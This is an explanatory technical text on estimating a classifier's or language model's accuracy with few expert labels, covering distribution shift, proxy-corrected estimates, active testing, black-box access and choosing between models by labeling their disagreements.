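Suppose a network predicts "diseased" if a scan shows a spot and "healthy" if it doesn't. At the old hospital, 450 of the 600 scans with a spot came from diseased patients, and so did 50 of the 400 without one. The network was right on 450 + 350 = 800 of the 1,000 scans.

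At a new hospital, 360 of 1,000 scans show a spot, a smaller share than before. There are two plausible explanations. One is covariate shift, in which spots have become less common but 75% of patients with one still have the disease. The other is label shift, in which the disease has fallen from 50% to 10% of patients, but 90% of diseased patients and 30% of healthy ones still have a spot.

| New scans | Number | Network's output | Correct under covariate shift | Correct under label shift |
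|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a spot | 360 | Diseased | 270 | 90 |
| Without a spot | 640 | Healthy | 560 | 630 |
| All | 1,000 | | 830 | 720 |

The scans, outputs and confidence scores are identical in both cases, but the accuracy is 83% in one and 72% in the other. A method that uses only this information must give the same estimate for both, so it will be wrong by at least 5.5 points in one of them. A tester who knows which kind of shift has occurred can calculate the right figure by reweighting the old labels. Under covariate shift, each old scan with a spot gets a weight of 360/600 and each one without a spot gets 640/400.

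Garg and colleagues give a version of this example with two bell curves and prove the general result. For an arbitrary classifier, old labels and new inputs determine the new accuracy only if the assumptions about the shift also determine how the new labels depend on the inputs. Without any assumption, the accuracy could be anything from 0% to 100%. They acknowledge that their own method also needs such assumptions.

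According to *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026), it is also generally impossible to estimate how well a single classifier could fit both the old and the new labels without obtaining new labels. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves a similar impossibility result for methods that return a set of possible classes instead of one.

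A few expert labels can be enough to distinguish covariate shift from label shift. In the example, the network is right on 75% of the flagged scans under covariate shift and on 25% under label shift. If experts label ten flagged scans and the tester chooses the explanation that the majority supports, the choice will be wrong about 2% of the time and there will be a tie about 6% of the time.

Two recent studies of decision thresholds support a similar conclusion, that ten labels can reveal a large shift but are too few for fine adjustments. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) tests a detector of alignment failures in AI systems. The best possible threshold scored 0.849, and ten labeled items closed most of the gap to that score. A label-free correction for a changed failure rate reached only 0.571 or 0.690, depending on its starting value. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) tries to predict whether a model has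 received enough of a video to answer a question. On seven datasets where the share of "ready" cases had shifted, the old threshold lowered accuracy by 23 points on average, and eight labeled videos recovered 93% of that loss. On five balanced datasets, where the old threshold was already nearly ideal, using eight labels made accuracy worse.

### Automatic checks that call for human labels

Other methods judge each output separately, using an oracle substitute, or pseudo-oracle, which is a program that marks outputs as right or wrong without knowing the correct label. ICOS, a pseudo-oracle for image classifiers, uses rules from three sources. Experts write some rules about the application, for example that a car already at the speed limit must not accelerate. Learning algorithms extract the others from the training data and the network by looking for pixel or neuron values associated with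 failures.

In *Iterative Assessment and Improvement of DNN Operational Accuracy*, Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2023) use an oracle substitute to decide when to request expert labels. The substitute checks every new batch of outputs. If its accuracy estimate falls more than five points below the accuracy measured before release, or below 80%, experts label a sample chosen with DeepEST, the team's weighted sampling method. These labels are used to improve the estimate and retrain the network, and the cycle then repeats.

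The team tried this on handwritten digits over eight cycles. Each cycle had 1,000 new images, and the team collected 500 labels whenever the check raised an alarm. From the fourth cycle on, they swapped the labels of twos and sevens, so that an image that looked like a two counted as a seven. They compared two oracle substitutes, SelfChecker and DNN-OS. SelfChecker uses only the network's internal values, while DNN-OS, which is similar to ICOS, also uses rules about the application.

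| Cycle | True accuracy with SelfChecker | SelfChecker's estimate | True accuracy with DNN-OS | DNN-OS's estimate | Estimate from labels after a DNN-OS alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 86.0% | 87.9% | 86.0% | 82.5% | no alarm |
| 4 | 70.0% | 86.8% | 70.0% | 67.8% | 71.3% |
| 5 | 69.8% | 86.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% | 71.9% |
| 6 | 70.7% | 86.6% | 78.1% | 72.5% | 78.4% |
| 7 | 69.5% | 86.4% | 88.8% | 85.0% | no alarm |

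SelfChecker missed the drop for the rest of the experiment, as the example of the two hospitals suggests it would, because the correct labels had changed while the images and the network's outputs had stayed the same.

DNN-OS had extra information because the researchers assumed that people enter digits on three different forms, one for 1, 4 and 7, one for 2 and 5, and one for the rest. If the network reads a digit on the first form as a 2, it must be wrong. DNN-OS's success therefore depends on which digits the researchers swapped. The same rules would have missed a swap between 1 and 7, because they share a form.

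DNN-OS also underestimated accuracy by about three points before the swap, so its estimate in the third cycle was little more than a point above the alarm level. Labeling a small random sample in every cycle would help guard against both problems. With 100 labels, an alarm set to go off at 78 or fewer correct outputs would catch a fall in accuracy from 86% to 70% about 97% of the time, whatever the cause, and would go off in about 2% of normal cycles.

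### Correcting many predictions with a few labels

The tester can also put cheap predictions and expert labels into the same estimate. Let yᵢ be 1 if the network fails on input i and 0 if it is right, as before. A cheap source, called the proxy, predicts a label for every input in the pool. Let ŷᵢ be 1 if the network's output differs from the proxy's label. This is the proxy loss, and its average over the pool, P, costs no expert time. The true error rate is

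e = P + (1/N) Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)

The second term is the average gap between the true loss and the proxy loss. The tester doesn't know it but can estimate it from n randomly chosen inputs with expert labels:

estimate = P + (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)

A random sample gives an unbiased estimate of the average gap between expert labels and the proxy's predictions. Adding this estimate to the proxy's average prediction over the full dataset gives an unbiased estimate of the average expert label, however bad the proxy is. Its variance is the variance of the gap divided by n, the number of expert-labeled examples. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced this approach as prediction-powered inference in 2023, and survey statisticians have long used similar corrections.

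For example, a network might fail on 1,000 inputs in a pool of 10,000. If a good proxy disagrees with the network on 800 of those failures and on 300 correct outputs, P is 11%. A random sample of 200 labels will contain, on average, four failures that the proxy missed and six false alarms. The average gap is then (4 − 6)/200 = −1%, and the corrected estimate is 10%. Its margin of error is 3.1 percentage points, compared with 4.2 for the labels alone, so the variance ratio is 0.55.

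A poor proxy finds only 600 of the failures and raises 1,600 false alarms, so P is 22%. The sample will contain about eight missed failures and 32 false alarms, which again brings the estimate to 10%. But the number of false alarms varies so much from sample to sample that the margin of error grows to 6.0 points. The variance ratio is 2.06, so the tester would need about half as many labels for the same margin of error without the proxy.

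For right-or-wrong outcomes, the variance of the gap is the share of outputs that the proxy misjudges, minus the square of the average gap. The correction therefore helps only if the proxy misjudges fewer outputs than the network gets wrong, or not many more. This condition is hard to meet when the network is good. If the network fails on 1% of its inputs, a proxy that misjudges 3% of them will normally do harm.

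The remedy is to apply only part of the correction. With a strength λ, the estimate becomes

estimate = (1/n) Σ [yᵢ − λ(ŷᵢ − P)]

With λ = 1, this is the earlier formula, and with λ = 0, it ignores the proxy. The term in round brackets averages zero over the pool, so any λ fixed in advance leaves the estimate unbiased. The variance is

Variance = [Var(y) − 2λ Cov(y, ŷ) + λ² Var(ŷ)]/n

It is smallest when λ = Cov(y, ŷ)/Var(ŷ), where the variance ratio is 1 − ρ² and ρ is the correlation between the true and proxy losses. In the example, the variance ratios are:

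| Strength λ | Good proxy | Poor proxy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (labels only) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 1.05 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 2.06 |
| Best value | 0.46 (λ = 0.70) | 0.91 (λ = 0.22) |

At the best strength, even a poor proxy does no harm, but it saves only 9% of the labels. The labels have to come from the pool the tester wants to know about. A gap measured at the old hospital is a poor guide to the gap at the new one, because the shift that affected the network may also have affected the proxy.

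### Filling in the missing labels

An uncorrected proxy can be more accurate than a corrected one if there are few labels. The good proxy's uncorrected estimate of 11% is one point too high. With 200 labels, the corrected estimate is typically off by 1.6 points, and it takes about 500 labels to reduce that error to one point. But without expert labels, the tester can't tell whether the proxy is off by one point or twelve. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes the same dilemma for language models used as judges. An estimate has high variance if it uses only a small set of human labels, and is biased if it uses only the judge's verdicts.

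In *Active Surrogate Estimators*, Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2022) accept some bias in return for a smaller variance. They use the surrogate from active testing, the second model that predicts the labels, to calculate the expected loss on every input in the pool, and the estimate is the average of these losses. The expert labels affect the estimate only through the surrogate, which the tester retrains as new labels arrive.

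This removes the need for random selection and weights. The method always requests a label for the input where plausible versions of the surrogate disagree most about the label, giving more importance to inputs with a high expected loss. In active testing, an early label chosen with a bad rule can keep a bad weight for the rest of the test. This method avoids that problem, and its surrogate can smooth out noisy labels. On image classifiers, it consistently beat the best earlier methods.

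The drawback is that every error in the surrogate directly affects the accuracy estimate. If the tested network served as its own surrogate, the estimated accuracy would be its average confidence, which is the crude estimate that needs no labels.

### Prediction-Powered Active Testing

In July 2026, Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, combined the correction with unequal sampling. Their estimate multiplies each corrected loss by its LURE weight vₘ, which compensates for how likely the tester was to draw that input:

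estimate = (1/n) Σ vₘ [yₘ − λ(ŷₘ − P)]

This estimator is unbiased for any fixed λ. With the best λ, its variance is again 1 − ρ² times that of LURE under the same selection probabilities. Here ρ is the correlation, over repeated samples, between a weighted estimate of the true loss and a weighted estimate of the proxy's deviation from P, so a tester can't calculate it from a single run.

The correction also changes which inputs are worth labeling. Ordinary active testing favors inputs with a high loss, while the new method favors inputs where the term in square brackets is likely to be far from zero. With the good proxy above and λ = 1, this term is 0.11 wherever the proxy judges the output correctly, whether the network was right or wrong. It is 1.11 for a missed failure and −0.89 for a false alarm. There is therefore little point in paying an expert to confirm a failure when the proxy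 is almost certainly right about it. A surrogate estimates the term's likely magnitude, and a small share of uniform draws keeps every input's chance of being selected above zero.

The method thus involves three models: the network under test, a proxy that supplies the predicted labels, and a surrogate that guides the selection.

For λ, the researchers suggest 1 for a strong proxy and 0.5 as a cautious choice. If the true and proxy losses vary about equally, λ = 1 reduces the variance when ρ is above 0.5, and λ = 0.5 reduces it when ρ is above 0.25. The poor proxy in the example doesn't meet the condition of equal variation because it flags more than twice as many outputs as it should, so λ = 0.5 raised the variance slightly even though the correlation was 0.31. The tester can also estimate λ from the labels collected so far, which introduces a small bias that shrinks as labels accumulate.

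The team tested the method with 500 labels and 1,000 repetitions. On four tables of numerical data, the tested models had learned from only 250 examples, and the proxy was TabPFN-2.5, a large model trained to make predictions from tables. On the image collections, the tested model was a simple classifier that used features from CLIP, a network trained on pictures and their captions. The proxy was a larger version of CLIP without any training for the task. The paper gives detailed figures for one collection of each kind. Here they are relative to the median squared error of random sampling:

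| Method | Keggdirected (biological pathways) | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 1 | 1 |
| Active surrogate estimator | 78 | 2.0 |
| LURE | 0.03 | 1.9 |
| Active statistical inference (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| New method, λ = 1 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| New method, λ = 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| New method, λ estimated | 0.01 | 0.09 |

An error of 0.08 corresponds to roughly a twelfth of the labels. LURE alone did worse than random sampling on the images because the surrogate predicted the losses badly. On CIFAR-10, LURE's nominal 90% intervals contained the true value in 68% of the runs, compared with 89% to 90% for the new method. The older method by Zrnic and Candès, which also combines predictions with weighted sampling, did as well as the new method on CIFAR-10, though its intervals were wider than necessary.

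The active surrogate estimator's poor results depend partly on the choice of surrogate. With a random forest instead of a linear model, it beat random sampling on the pathway data, but with a random forest on CIFAR-10, it did much worse than random sampling. A tester can't know in advance which result to expect.

These savings are probably larger than a tester would get when estimating accuracy. As in the first tests of active testing, the team reported median errors and, for the pictures, estimated the cross-entropy loss, which a few confident mistakes can affect very strongly. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the method with λ = 1 did only about as well as random sampling.

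A simpler variant, which applies the proxy correction to an ordinary random sample, may be enough for many testers. It requires no surrogate, and the experts can label the whole sample in one batch. In the experiments that included this variant, it beat both uncorrected random sampling and LURE, but not the full method.

### Deciding where to spend the labels

Every method that samples doubtful inputs more often has to turn a measure of doubt into a probability. Making the two proportional works badly if the measure is noisy. OPAL, which Ma and Candès (2026) presented in June 2026 in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, learns the relationship instead:

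1. Calculate an uncertainty u for each input from the proxy's predictions. If p is the predicted probability of disease, u is p(1 − p).
2. Describe the chance of labeling as a smooth curve of u with a handful of adjustable coefficients.
3. Choose the coefficients that give the smallest estimated variance while keeping the expected number of labels within the budget.
4. Label each input with the resulting probability, and correct the predictions with the weighted gaps.

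The third step is a convex problem, so a standard solver reliably finds the best curve. Two inputs with nearly the same uncertainty always get nearly the same chance of being selected for an expert label, which limits the damage from a single bad score. The budget holds only on average, because each input is selected at random, independently of the others.

The curve also depends on what the tester wants to estimate. Ma and Candès used 19,596 chest X-rays from Stanford to compare how common an enlarged heart is in patients under 40 and in older patients. They measured the difference by the odds ratio, the odds of the condition in one group divided by the odds in the other. Only 4,063 of the X-rays came from the younger group, and few of those showed the condition. By their variance formula, an X-ray of a younger patient should be about seven times as likely to get a label as an equally uncertain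 one of an older patient, whereas sampling by uncertainty alone would make the two equally likely to get one.

With labels for 10% to 20% of the X-rays, OPAL was as precise as a random sample almost three times as large, a variance ratio of about 0.35. Correcting the predictions with a uniform sample achieved part of this gain, and sampling in proportion to uncertainty achieved a little more. The study measured a property of patients, not a network's accuracy, but the same formulas apply when the outcome is a network failure. A hospital could use them to compare a network's error rates on two scanners, one of which it rarely uses. Every budget in the experiment was at least 1,900 labels, so the result is weaker evidence for a tester with only 200.

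### Language models as labelers

A general language model is the most convenient proxy for many tasks because the tester doesn't have to supply training data. Agreement between proxies and experts varies by task. It was high for the radiology reports from Heidelberg and low for the boxes in driving images. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* adds that language models tend to give uniform verdicts and avoid the extreme categories of a scale.

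A vote among many models can be worth far fewer independent votes than the number of models, because their errors are correlated. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, had 32 models answer questions about language that many people had also answered, such as whether one sentence follows from another. Measured by their mistakes, the 32 models were worth only about two independent votes. If the errors of k models have an average correlation r, the models are worth k/(1 + (k − 1)r) independent votes, so a correlation of 0.48 is enough to reduce 32 votes to two. At that correlation, adding more models would never bring the total above 2.1.

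The team also measured how closely the models' votes matched the split in people's answers. The 32 models did as well as two to four randomly chosen people, depending on the task. A small panel of the most accurate models became 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate when the team replaced one or two of them with less accurate models that made different mistakes. These comparisons used ordinary people's answers, so they show how much the models' errors overlap but not how the models compare with medical or legal experts.

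The overlap with the network under test matters even more to a tester, because a mistake that both make goes undetected. In their review of language models as oracles, Mughal and Bilal rank sources of a second opinion by independence, from a separately developed program (the strongest) to agreement among several answers from one model (the weakest). They also found that researchers usually judge a language-model oracle by how closely it resembles a known one, and less often by whether it catches deliberately planted faults.

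The correction protects the accuracy estimate from mistakes that the proxy shares with the network, but a proxy that shares them doesn't reduce the number of expert labels needed. If the proxy always agreed with the network, the proxy loss would be zero everywhere and the formula would reduce to the estimate from a plain random sample. A proxy that raises many false alarms makes the estimate worse if the formula gives its predictions full weight.

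How many expert labels remain necessary depends on how often the proxy misjudges an output. For a network that is 95% accurate, a random sample needs 1,825 labels for a margin of one percentage point. If the proxy misses failures as often as it raises false alarms, the corrected estimate needs:

| Outputs that the proxy misjudges | Labels at full strength | Labels at the best strength |
|---|---|---|
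| 1% | 384 | 364 |
| 2% | 768 | 687 |
| 5% | 1,921 | 1,415 |

A proxy as unreliable as the network saves at most 22% of the labels. If the proxy is wrong only a fifth as often as the network, it saves 80%. An organization with a proxy that good might use it in place of the network, though cost, speed or privacy can be good reasons not to.

The tester has to estimate the proxy's error rate from the labeled sample, because the rate on the operational pool may differ from the one on a published benchmark. A small sample can be misleading, however. Suppose experts label 200 random inputs and the proxy has judged all 200 outputs correctly. The estimated variance of the gap is then zero, and the usual interval shrinks to a single number. But by the rule of three, at 95% confidence, the proxy could still be misjudging up to 1.5% of the pool. If it misjudged that many outputs and all of them were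 failures it had missed, the network's true error rate would be 1.5 points higher than the estimate.

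## Testing and comparing models seen only through their outputs

The buyer of a closed model can always send it inputs, read the answers and have a random sample labeled. The buyer may also be able to use some cheaper methods, depending on what else the supplier reveals.

### Four levels of access

A model's supplier may give testers only the final answer, such as "benign", or may also provide the class probabilities, access to the internal values, or the training data. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) calls access to only the final answer black-box access and counts log-probabilities and some internal values as grey-box access, but testers often call a model a black box even when its outputs include probabilities. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists training data separately from access to the model. This makes sense because a tester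 can have either one without the other. For example, anyone can download an open-weight language model and inspect its internal values, but the developers rarely publish the training data.

| What the tester can see | Methods that become possible | Available to a buyer? |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Random sampling, groups by predicted class, correction with a proxy, selection with a surrogate, labeling disagreements between models | Yes |
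| Class probabilities | Ranking by confidence or Gini score, confidence groups, DeepGD | Only if the interface returns them |
| Internal values | Cross-entropy sampling, PACE, simple neuron coverage | No, unless the weights are public |
| Internal values and training data | Surprise, DuFP | Hardly ever |

Losing the last two rows matters little to a buyer, because confidence alone finds failures about as well as most methods that need internal values. Losing the probabilities is more serious. According to *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025), outsiders can only query the most powerful commercial models, and the interface returns probabilities only in some cases.

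If a model's answers vary from run to run, as those of many language models do, the tester can ask the same question ten times and use the level of agreement as a rough measure of confidence. This does not work for an image classifier that always gives the same answer to the same scan.

### Building a warning score from outside

A surrogate can supply the missing probabilities. The tester runs both models on the pool and computes

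warning score = 1 − (surrogate's probability for the tested model's answer)

Suppose the purchased network classifies two scans as benign, and the surrogate assigns "benign" a probability of 0.95 for the first and 0.30 for the second. Each score is one minus that probability, so the scores are 0.05 and 0.70, and the network's answer for the second scan is more suspect. The tester needs only the network's answers from the supplier to calculate these scores. To estimate accuracy, the tester can again select each input with probability proportional to the square root of its score.

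Training the surrogate used to be the difficulty, because it took labeled data that a buyer often lacks. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) avoids this step by putting a few randomly chosen labeled examples into a language model's prompt (in-context learning). The surrogate then stays unchanged for the rest of the test, whereas earlier versions of active testing retrained it as labels arrived.

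The main experiments tested two sizes of Llama 2, an open model from 2023, on four text classification tasks, such as deciding whether a sentence from a film review is positive. With up to 400 labels, the squared error was typically 32% lower than with random sampling. A random sample would need about 47% more labels to match that. The reduction was usually between 25% and 50% and sometimes reached 80%.

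The surrogate can be much smaller than the tested model. The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 worked well as a surrogate for the 70-billion-parameter version. On a harder set of exam questions, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, from a different model family, was an especially good surrogate for the Llama models, perhaps because its mistakes were less like theirs.

The team could also select inputs by the surrogate's uncertainty before running the tested model, which saves money when the supplier charges for each query. With a pool of 10,000 inputs and a budget of 200 labels, the buyer pays for 200 queries instead of 10,000.

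Active testing did worse than random sampling in one case, on the film reviews with the large Llama model as both surrogate and tested model. Berrada and colleagues traced this to wrong labels in the dataset. Of the 136 inputs with the highest losses, 67% had a wrong label, and the problem disappeared when the team removed all 136 from the pool. Both models were probably confident and right about the mislabeled sentences, so the surrogate gave them a low chance of selection. If the tester drew one, the wrong label produced a large loss, which LURE multiplied by a large weight. The weaker surrogate did not have this problem.

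A tester runs the procedure only once, so the researchers also provide a way to gauge the uncertainty of the estimate from a single run. The tester resamples the weighted losses many times and measures how much the estimate varies. In most cases with at least 100 labels, nominal 95% intervals for the squared error contained the true value about 94% of the time.

These experiments estimated the logarithmic loss, which depends on the tested model's probability for the correct class, so they don't quite represent a buyer who sees only answers. Such a buyer can estimate accuracy with the same sampling scheme, but the savings may be different.

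### Longer answers

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, May 2026) showed that the obvious extension of Berrada's method to such answers does no better than random sampling. The extension averages the surrogate's uncertainty over every word it writes, so it counts uncertainty about wording as uncertainty about meaning. A surrogate that splits its probability between "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" gets a high uncertainty score, even though both terms name the same diagnosis. The surrogate's overconfidence also compresses the scores into a narrow range.

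Measuring uncertainty about the meaning instead did not fix the problem. Liu and colleagues blame the LURE weights, which become very large when the surrogate is sure about a question that the tested model finds hard. They therefore gave up individual weights and used groups:

1. Have the surrogate answer every question ten times, and sort its answers by meaning.
2. Compute the semantic entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the share of answers with each meaning.
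3. Put all questions with zero entropy into one group, and divide the rest into four groups of equal size by entropy.
4. For each group, average the share of the surrogate's answers that agree with its most common answer. Call this average a.
5. Give each group labels in proportion to its size times √(a(1 − a)) + 0.75.
6. Draw questions at random within each group, and weight the group results by size.

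If seven of the ten answers mean one thing and three mean another, the entropy is 0.61 and the agreement is 0.7. If all ten mean the same thing, the entropy is 0.

Adding 0.75 to the square root keeps the quotas close to proportional. The square root is never more than 0.5, so no group is sampled at more than 1.25/0.75 = 1.67 times the rate of another. If the surrogate's agreement were unrelated to how much the tested model's correctness varies, the quotas would raise the variance by at most about 7% compared with proportional ones.

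The team simulated 3,000 tests for each setting, using four sets of questions with known answers. The table shows how many labels each method needed to reach the same mean squared error.

| Questions | Surrogate and tested model | Random sampling | Grouped sampling | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux (academic subjects) | Qwen-3.5 4B and 9B | 200 | 144 | 28% |
| MMLU-Pro (harder reasoning) | Qwen-3.5 2B and 4B | 340 | 266 | 22% |
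| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | GPT-5.4 Nano and GPT-5.4 | 30 | 22 | 27% |
| MMBench (images and text) | Qwen-3-VL 2B and 4B | 80 | 68 | 15% |

The GPT-5.4 result is the most relevant to a buyer because the method needs only written answers from both models. The method saved only eight labels, but checking a graduate-level science question can take several experts.

Better quotas would hardly have helped. In a separate test on MMLU-Redux, the variance ratio averaged 0.84 with the team's quotas and 0.83 with ideal quotas based on the true labels. Larger savings would require groups that separate right answers from wrong ones more accurately. All four question sets have short final answers that a program can extract from the text, so the results don't cover open-ended work such as writing a treatment plan, where graders may disagree about what counts as correct.

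In March 2026, Anantha Ramakrishnan, Saeedi and colleagues proposed another approach, for multiple-choice questions, in *Generative Active Testing*. Because the options change from one question to the next, a model's uncertainty is hard to compare across questions. They had a language model combine each question with the tested model's second most likely option to form a statement, which the tested model judged true or false. The probabilities of these two verdicts determined each question's chance of being selected. A buyer can use this method only if the supplier returns probabilities.

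The best selection rule reduced the estimation error by about 40% compared with random sampling, averaged over three question sets and labeling budgets from 5% to 50% of each set. The sets contained 500, 1,273 and 616 questions, so the budgets ran from 25 labels to more than 600. But only two of the nine rules beat random sampling overall, and selecting by the model's raw uncertainty nearly doubled the error. Each figure is an average of just ten runs, so choosing the best of nine rules probably exaggerates the gain.

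It is also unclear why the best rule worked. Anantha Ramakrishnan and colleagues describe it as giving less weight to questions on which the model is deceptively confident. The printed formula does the reverse, giving a score of 0.69 when the model puts 50% on each verdict and 2.31 when it puts 99% on one. Unless a later step reverses the order, the method sampled confident answers more often. This could have helped by keeping confident failures from getting large weights.

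### Using the results of earlier models

Models tend to fail on the same questions. Suppose four of ten earlier models failed question A, three of those four also failed question B, and the other six passed both. A new model that fails A then has a predicted 75% chance of failing B, compared with 0% for one that passes A. Grading the new model's answer to A therefore also helps predict its result on B.

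*ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to whole benchmarks in April. Its method, developed at Google DeepMind, uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives each question a predicted result and describes how the results vary together. The method picks the question whose result should most reduce the uncertainty about the overall score, updates all the predictions, and repeats. The final estimate of the score is the average of the predictions. The choice of questions doesn't depend on the results, so the tester can pick them all in advance and send them to the graders as one batch.

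The researchers estimated Gemini 2.5 Flash's error rate on nine benchmarks by grading 1% of the questions in each. Estimates from random sampling were off by between 4.0 and 10.8 percentage points on average. Estimates that used the earlier models' results were off by 0.2 to 1.6 points on eight benchmarks and 6.7 on the ninth. To come within one point of the true rate, this method needed 8 to 65 times fewer graded answers than the alternatives, and sometimes only one or two.

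An estimate based on one or two answers comes almost entirely from the earlier models. It will be good if the new model behaves like them, but one or two answers are unlikely to show that it doesn't. Huang and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased if the old and new results come from the same distribution. When they deliberately used unsuitable earlier models, the error rose by up to 100 times. ProEval therefore uses only earlier models that behave similarly to the new one, and gives no estimate if it finds fewer than three.

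A more basic obstacle for an operational pool is that ProEval's strong results require graded answers from earlier models to the same inputs. If those inputs already have ordinary labels such as "stroke", the tester can reuse them for the new model, so the method saves expert time only where experts must grade every new answer separately, as with long reports. For a new set of questions, ProEval has to rely on how similar their wording or images are to those of old questions. One version of this approach beat random sampling on six of the nine benchmarks, and a version with more training on old results beat random sampling on four.

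ProEval can also search for failures, by choosing questions the model will probably get wrong and by having a language model write new ones. The researchers report failure rates about two to five times those of other ways of generating questions. The new questions can reveal weaknesses, but they are not operational data, so their failure rate doesn't indicate how often the model will fail in use.

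### Which of two models is better?

A buyer often wants to know which of two models to choose, and this can take far fewer labels than measuring the accuracy of either. If both models give the same answer to an input, they are both right or both wrong, so its label can't affect the difference in their accuracy. Kuboyama (2026) states in *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* that, for any number of models, inputs on which they all agree can't change their ranking by accuracy.

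Suppose two classifiers disagree on 8% of a pool of 10,000 inputs. Experts label those 800 and find the first classifier right on 450, the second on 300 and neither on 50. The first is more accurate by exactly

(450 − 300)/10,000 = 1.5 percentage points

The 1.5-point difference in accuracy has no margin of error, because the models agree on the other 9,200 inputs, which add nothing to the difference. But the accuracies themselves remain unknown. They could be as low as 4.5% and 3.0%, if both models are wrong on every input they agree on, or as high as 96.5% and 95.0%, if both are right on all of them.

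Labeling 800 inputs chosen at random from the whole pool would be less useful. The sample would contain about 64 disagreements and give a margin of 1.8 points for the difference in accuracy, too wide to show which model is better. The tester also doesn't need to label all 800 disagreements. Labeling a random 200 of them would give a margin of about 0.9 points, while a random sample from the whole pool would need about 2,600 labels to achieve the same margin. Labeling another 200 inputs, chosen at random from those on which the models agree, would give both models' accuracies to within about three points, if the models are right on around 95% of those inputs.

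*Discordant pair analysis for sample efficient model evaluation* (Musgrove, Radtke and Haddad, 2023) tests an updated model against an older one by labeling only the inputs on which they disagree. To obtain the new model's performance from these labels, the method assumes that the old model's known performance also holds on the new data. A hospital that is testing because its data may have shifted can't safely make this assumption.

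For a rare disease, a buyer may care more about sensitivity than accuracy. Labels for the cases on which two models disagree are also enough to tell which model has the higher sensitivity, because wherever the models agree, they detect or miss the same positive cases. These labels aren't enough to calculate the size of the difference, which depends on the total number of positive cases.

The approach breaks down for F1, a common score that combines sensitivity and precision. It is twice the number of correct alarms, divided by the number of positive cases plus the number of alarms. Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues (2026), in *When Disagreement Labels Do Not Identify F1 Rankings*, give an example with ten inputs, four of them positive. On three inputs, the first model raises an alarm and the second doesn't, and one of these is truly positive. Both models raise an alarm on three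 other inputs and stay silent on the remaining four. The other three positive cases could be in either place:

| Where the other three positive cases are | F1 of the first model | F1 of the second model |
|---|---|---|
| Among the inputs where neither raises an alarm | 0.20 | 0 |
| Among the inputs where both raise an alarm | 0.80 | 0.86 |

The second model is more accurate by ten points in both cases, but the F1 ranking changes. To find out which model has the higher F1, the tester also has to label some inputs on which the models agree. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues calculate the highest and lowest possible difference in F1 after each label and stop when the winner is certain. They replayed this procedure on 3,200 pairs of classifiers with 500 inputs each. The pairs disagreed on an average of about 55 inputs, and finding the exact winner took about 121 labels. If the buyer could accept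 a model up to 0.01 worse than the best, 75 labels were enough.

Comparisons that depend on confidence need even more labels. A hospital might accept a network's most confident outputs and send the rest to a radiologist. Two networks with identical answers can then perform differently, because one may be more confident about its mistakes.

In 108 comparisons on nine datasets, Kuboyama scored models with a measure that penalizes confident mistakes most. Labeling the inputs on which the models disagreed was enough to choose between them by accuracy in every comparison, but was never enough to choose by this score. Even a tester who knew in advance which labels would be decisive would have needed to label 56% to 57% of the pool on average to choose by this score.

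### Choosing among many models

With more candidates, there are fewer inputs on which all of them agree, so labeling every disagreement soon becomes expensive. Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations*, published a method in May that labels only the most useful disagreements. It gives every model a weight, which represents how likely that model is to be the best, and starts with equal weights. For each question, it computes

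Σⱼ Σₖ wⱼ wₖ s(j, k)

where s(j, k) is the similarity between the answers of models j and k. The expert answers the question with the lowest total. Models whose answers resemble the expert's gain weight, and the procedure repeats.

Suppose three models have weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and similarity is 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise. On one question, only the third model gives a different answer, so the total is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. On another, the second and third models give the same answer and the first gives a different one, so the total is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50. The method picks the second question, which has the lower total, because it separates the two models with the highest weights.

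The method needs only a model's written answers, so it works for closed models. The researchers tested it on 23 datasets with recorded answers from 156 models, drawing 1,000 pools of 200 to 1,000 questions from each dataset. To find the best model every time, it needed 14.9% to 81.8% fewer labels than the strongest competing method.

Stopping early can be risky, however. On a set of school mathematics problems, the method found the best model in 70% of runs at one labeling budget. In the worst 5% of runs at that budget, it chose a model at least 14.4% behind the best, compared with 2.4% for random sampling. The method has no rule for when to stop, and a buyer can't observe how often it would succeed. The chosen model's score on the selected questions is also a poor estimate of its accuracy, because the method favors questions on which the models disagree.

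### Evaluating several classifiers together

Having several classifiers for the same task can also help a tester measure how accurate each one is. Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data*, treat the classifiers' probabilities for an input as the coordinates of a point. Inputs of the same class should form a cloud of points, and a few labels show which cloud belongs to which class. Their method, SSME, works as follows:

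1. Guess the class of each unlabeled input from the classifiers' average probabilities.
2. Estimate the shape of each class's cloud from the labels and the current guesses.
3. Recalculate the probability that each unlabeled input belongs to each class, and repeat from step 2.
4. Score every classifier against the known labels and the estimated class probabilities.

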